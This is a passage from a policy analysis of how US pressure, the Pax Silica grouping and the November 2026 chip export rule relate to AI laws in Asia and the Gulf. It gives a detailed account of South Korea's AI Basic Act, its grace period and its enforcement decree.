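### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement

The closest documented link between chips and regulation comes from Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. It now has 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The State Department hosted the group's second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. There, 35 governments signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity statement (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026).

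The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* has a short passage on regulation, headed "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation". In it, the signatories support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". The signatories "aim", "seek" and "endeavor" throughout the statement, which contains no deadline, no way of checking compliance and no penalty.

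MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". This overstates the declaration, which does not mention strict regulation. An EU official could sign it without contradicting the EU AI Act, which has its own chapter of measures to support innovation. The declaration also covers access to computing power, but as a separate priority, and it does not make access to chips depend on a country's AI rules.

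Japan, which has an AI law without fines, signed the Pax Silica Summit joint statement. Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE also signed it (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026)). The EU and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, but it is less clear whether they signed the statement.

The EU joined Pax Silica in June (Brussels Report, 2026), with the AI Act in force and no promise to repeal it. South Korea is also a member and has its own general AI law. Washington evidently does not exclude countries for having such a law.

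Membership of a Chinese grouping may be different. President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, and by August it had grown from 29 members to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kazakhstan joined both this organisation and Pax Silica. US officials then drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Reuters obtained the letter and described it in a story that AsiaOne published as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

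The officials called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". A country that joined the Chinese organisation would lose its place in the American coalition.

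The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether it might change first. The department declined to comment, and there appears to have been no public confirmation that the letter was sent. The draft shows what some officials wanted in August, but it may not reflect US policy.

The passages Reuters quoted from the draft concern Kazakhstan's ties to China, not the general AI law it has had since January 2026. The draft should still worry governments that regard the AI Opportunity statement as harmless. If officials can reinterpret one non-binding document as a commitment to stay out of a Chinese organisation, they could later read "pro-growth regulatory environment" just as strictly.

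### The November 2026 chip rule

Over nine days in November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to Southeast Asia, chose 33 AI packages to promote abroad and agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 chips. The restrictions took effect on 19 November. They address a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best American chips but let them rent the same chips in data centres abroad.

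The first part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

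The second part applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is American. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian competitor has to wait for permission. The stated purpose is security, but the exemption also gives American companies an advantage in selling cloud services. This is somewhat inconsistent with Washington's complaints that Korea and Japan favour their own firms.

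Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica and relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, much as US officials recommend. South Korea, which has a general AI law, is not on the list. If Washington were using chips to reward light-touch rules, South Korea should have been listed instead of Singapore. Fear of chip diversion clearly mattered more than AI law, though it could obscure a smaller effect of those laws. Trade deals did not keep Malaysia or Indonesia off the list either. Both had signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, and Indonesia had promised in its deal to align with US export controls.

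The rule may even lead governments to regulate AI infrastructure more closely. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US government says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions or tighter chip controls against them. To avoid those penalties, a government has to know who is using the chips on its territory. On 12 November, three days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, presents this as a response to the American measures. Such a law would be much narrower than the EU AI Act.

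Park reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new Southeast Asian data centres. He expects Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too.

The new rule also conflicts in principle with Kratsios's claim that owning American technology is a route to AI sovereignty, because owners have less than full sovereignty if their choice of customers depends on a foreign government. A data centre's owner may need a licence long after the chips arrive if the centre begins to supply enough computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list of five.

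US officials reply that the restrictions cover only dangerous uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States is still committed to promoting its technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes". Officials fear that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models for cyberattacks or weapons development. The rule does not ban sales to the five countries, and officials will consider applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case.

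This is a reasonable answer for a government that wants chips to run its own hospitals or tax offices, provided it gets the licence. It is much weaker for Malaysia, where data centres are an export business and Chinese companies are potential customers. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so affected governments and companies can still seek changes.

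## What Asian and Gulf states have legislated, and why

The EU lobbied Asian governments to adopt AI rules like its own before the Trump administration lobbied them not to. Their responses to the EU help show whether US pressure shaped their policies, because a government that already preferred voluntary guidance in 2023 did not form that preference in response to JD Vance in 2025.

### Before the American campaign

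In 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. Reuters described the effort in *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, published by BusinessWorld. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, said the Europeans wanted their rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad, as their privacy law had been.

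Most of the governments were unenthusiastic. An official from Singapore wanted to see how the technology developed before regulating it, and officials from both Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation. Japan was leaning towards softer rules because it hoped AI would raise economic growth and help it lead in advanced chips. A South Korean official said Seoul would keep talking to the EU but was more interested in the G7's work. Two years later, US officials made much the same case against early regulation.

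ASEAN was already drafting its own guide to AI ethics and governance. Reuters saw a confidential draft in October 2023, and its story, which The Star ran as *S-E Asia countries opt for business-friendly AI rules*, called the draft's business-friendly approach a setback for the EU. ASEAN published the guide, which sets out seven principles such as transparency and fairness, in February 2024 and added advice on generative AI in January 2025. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* describes both versions as voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism.

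*Comparing EU, Southeast Asia Approaches to AI Regulation* (2024), a Law360 article by lawyers, suggests that Southeast Asian governments were wary of damaging business confidence and hoped relaxed rules would attract large technology companies. Many of those companies were American. In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand, and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia. American investment could therefore have influenced these governments before the Trump administration asked them for anything.

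Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2024), published a month before Trump's re-election, found signs of EU influence in draft laws in Thailand, South Korea and Vietnam. The Thai draft closely followed an early version of the EU AI Act and banned four uses of AI. Vietnam's banned seven, including some kinds of social scoring. If American pressure had a large effect on legislation, that effect should be easiest to see in these three countries, because their drafts had EU-style provisions that could be dropped.

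### Laws, guidelines and drafts

| Place | Main measure | Binding, and largest fine | Resemblance to the EU AI Act | Softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Yes; ₩30 million (about $20,000) | Duties for "high-impact" uses, labelling, safety duties for the largest models | No routine fines for at least a year |
| Japan | AI promotion law, passed May 2025 | Yes, but with no fines | Very little | None |
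| Vietnam | AI law, passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Yes; the law leaves fines to a decree | Banned practices, risk tiers, checks on high-risk systems | Extra time for systems already in use |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | No | Little | Dropped an approval requirement in 2024 |
| Thailand | Drafts since 2022; new consultation in 2025 | Not as drafts | Banned and high-risk uses in the 2022 draft | Officials paused to study other countries |
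| Malaysia | National guidelines, 2024; plans for an AI bill announced in 2025 | Guidelines do not bind | Little | None |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular, 2023; draft presidential regulations, 2025 | Circular does not bind | Little | None |
| UAE | AI charter, 2024 | No | Little | None |
| Saudi Arabia | AI ethics principles, 2023 | No | Four risk levels | None |
| Qatar | AI strategy, 2019; central bank guideline, 2024 | The guideline covers financial firms only | Closer scrutiny of high-risk systems in finance | None |

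Vietnam is the clearest case of a government legislating despite US pressure. It passed its AI law ten months after Vance's speech in Paris, while still negotiating a trade deal with Washington. The law bans some practices, sorts other systems into high, medium and low risk, and requires checks on the high-risk ones. Companies get at least a year to bring existing systems into line, but this is weak evidence of a concession because the EU AI Act also has long transition periods.

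Japan's AI law does not seem to have begun as a response to American advice. A government study group published a draft outline in December 2024, before Trump took office, and Japan had told the Europeans in 2023 that it leaned towards soft rules. Parliament passed the law three months after the Paris speech. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy but does not fine those that refuse. The government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

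In March 2024 India's IT ministry told companies to get government approval for "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models, then withdrew the requirement within weeks, while Biden was still US president, as Freshfields describes. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint". India has since moved slightly towards regulation, with binding rules on labelling AI-generated media that took effect in February 2026.

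The effect of American pressure is harder to judge in Thailand, which had a draft close to the EU's and has taken years to replace it. Successful pressure could produce such a delay, but Thai officials were already saying in 2024 that they might study other countries' rules before finishing their own. American pressure therefore did not start the delay, though it may have prolonged it.

The Gulf states had no comparable drafts to abandon. In 2023 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, blamed part of the Middle East's historical decline on a ban on the printing press and warned against making the same mistake with AI. Saudi Arabia's ethics principles use risk levels much like the EU's, but compliance is voluntary. Gulf governments were already following a "pro-growth" approach to regulation when they endorsed it at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026.

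### South Korea, step by step

South Korea offers the best test because American companies asked for a specific change to its AI law on a known date.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (ZDNet Korea). Trump took office less than four weeks later. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the bill, and its official aim was to make the country more competitive in AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

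South Korea's Act, like the EU's, attaches duties to particular uses of AI. Its "high-impact" category includes some systems for hiring, lending and medical care, and also for assessing schoolchildren, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. But the bill was milder than the EU's from the start. The draft that Freshfields reviewed in October 2024 required no registration, no official approval and no formal check before sale. Trump's campaign against foreign AI rules cannot explain why the Act passed or why it was already fairly mild.

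The Act left much of the detail to a decree, which the Ministry of Science and ICT was supposed to publish in draft by the end of June 2025. The ministry released its first draft on 8 September, three weeks after the American trade associations asked for a delay in the Act's "implementation or enforcement". The draft raised the possibility of a grace period for fines. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that the ministry wrote in documents that this would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

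Korean companies had been asking for more time since at least early 2025, according to Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. At least one Korean lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029. Lee attributes the grace period to the requests from business and to the EU's trouble keeping to its own timetable. The sequence of events looks like a success for the Americans, but the paper does not discuss the American letter, so it leaves open whether the letter had any effect.

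On 12 November the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the grace period would last at least a year, which it said would give companies time to prepare. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that officials "focused on promoting rather than regulating", in view of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

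The decree made the Act even less demanding in several ways. The ministry could have added new uses to the high-impact list but chose not to. A company that already meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, does not have to meet them again under the Act. If a developer has done what the Act requires for a high-impact system, the business that offers the system to customers does not have to repeat it.

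The ministry also decided that models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations would need special safety measures. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the ministry pointed out that California used the same one. The figure was awkward for the White House because California's law is the kind of state regulation Trump has tried to block, and Biden's repealed AI order had used the same number. American lobbyists were still complaining about the threshold in January 2026.

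On 24 December 2025, ahead of the Act's start in January 2026, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and refused to suspend the Act's duties (Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Korean companies had reason to be disappointed too, since 98% of the 101 Korean AI start-ups Startup Alliance surveyed that month did not feel ready to comply.

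The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, without the delay in implementation that the American associations wanted. They did get much of the delay in enforcement, as there will be no routine investigations or fines for at least a year.

Even after the grace period, companies will have little to fear from the fines. They can be fined for failing to appoint a required domestic representative or for disobeying a corrective order (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). The maximum fine is ₩30 million, while the EU's is about 2,000 times higher. Lee argues that most medium-sized and large companies would hardly notice the Korean fine and wants it raised.

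Parliament's main amendments to the Act so far promote AI more than they relax companies' duties. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state has had to support people who struggle to use AI (Edaily). Another amendment, passed in October, requires government-funded projects to share their training data through a central hub (Newspim).

Larger changes may follow. In March the ministry set up a study group of about 50 people from universities, industry and civil society, and in September it began turning their discussions into draft articles. Ahn (2026), writing for iNews24, counted nine amendment bills from members of parliament between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage high-risk models, and another would put AI that assigns work to employees on the high-impact list. Others would loosen the rules,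 such as by dropping the label requirement when AI only corrects the colours in a picture.

Much of the argument is now between Koreans. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers (Park Dong-hae, Busan Ilbo). Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, has almost the opposite concern, that a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty even to tell applicants about the software. Kang wants the law to rule out that reading (Kim Dong-won, ZDNet Korea, 2026).

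On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across ministries, adopted principles for future AI laws. Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. They should still legislate quickly if AI misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. The approach is close to the American advice to update existing rules, but the committee had a domestic reason. According to Kim, members of the current parliament introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term.

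At least one large American company seems content with Korea's law. In October Amazon Web Services presented it as a reference case for regulators elsewhere, Shim (2026) reported for Newspim. The company was impressed that Korea had spent the first year on guidance instead of punishment.

### Competing explanations

The timing of Korea's grace period is consistent with American pressure. The request came in August, a grace period first appeared in an official draft in September, and Seoul confirmed it in November, the same month it published its trade fact sheet with Washington. A ministry that wanted trade talks to go smoothly had a good reason to postpone fines.

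Pressure from Korean business explains the same decision at least as well. It began earlier, and the ministry publicly said it acted because companies needed time. Korean and American companies wanted the same thing, so Seoul could please both with one decision, and even officials may not know how much each mattered. American influence is easier to judge where the two groups' interests differed. Objections to the computing threshold came mainly from American companies, and the ministry kept it. The decree also requires foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative if they have annual revenue of ₩1 trillion, AI revenue of ₩10 billion or a million daily users in Korea. These criteria exempt smaller foreign firms but cover the large American companies that lobbied hardest.

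The EU's delays probably made Korea's leniency easier to defend, because the ministry was unlikely to look reckless when Brussels was also struggling. They are a weaker explanation for the original decision, because the European Commission did not formally propose postponing its high-risk rules until 19 November, a week after Korea announced its grace period.

Fear of losing investment is a plausible explanation for light AI rules in Southeast Asia, and officials' worries about stifling innovation are consistent with it. But there seems to be no public case of a company threatening to leave one of these countries over an AI law. The explanation is also hard to separate from broader American influence. A government that avoids strict rules in the hope of attracting a Microsoft data centre is responding to American economic power, even if no American official has ever mentioned its AI policy.

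An existing preference for light AI regulation best explains the choices of Japan, Singapore, the Philippines and the Gulf states. The strongest evidence is what Asian officials told the EU and Reuters in 2023, when they had nothing to gain by agreeing with Trump. This preference does not explain why Vietnam chose binding rules or why Korea passed an Act with penalties. Those two governments wanted to promote AI and control some of its risks, and they wrote laws intended to do both.

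### What the dates can show

Trump's campaign did not cause the ASEAN guide, India's retreat in 2024 or the light design of Korea's Act, because all three came before it. Vietnam's law shows that the campaign did not stop every government that wanted binding rules.

Comparing dates is much less useful for separating causes that overlap, as they did in Korea in the autumn of 2025, and it is no help with laws that governments never proposed. If a minister in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur quietly shelved a strict clause after a conversation at the American embassy, there would be no vote or decree to compare with the date of the meeting. Successful pressure would therefore be hardest to detect in the countries with no AI law.

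Korea's grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. Both Korean and American companies would probably welcome an extension, so an extension alone would be weak evidence of who had caused it. If Seoul raised the computing threshold or dropped the representative requirement, that would be stronger evidence of American pressure, because American companies would gain far more from either change than Korean companies would.
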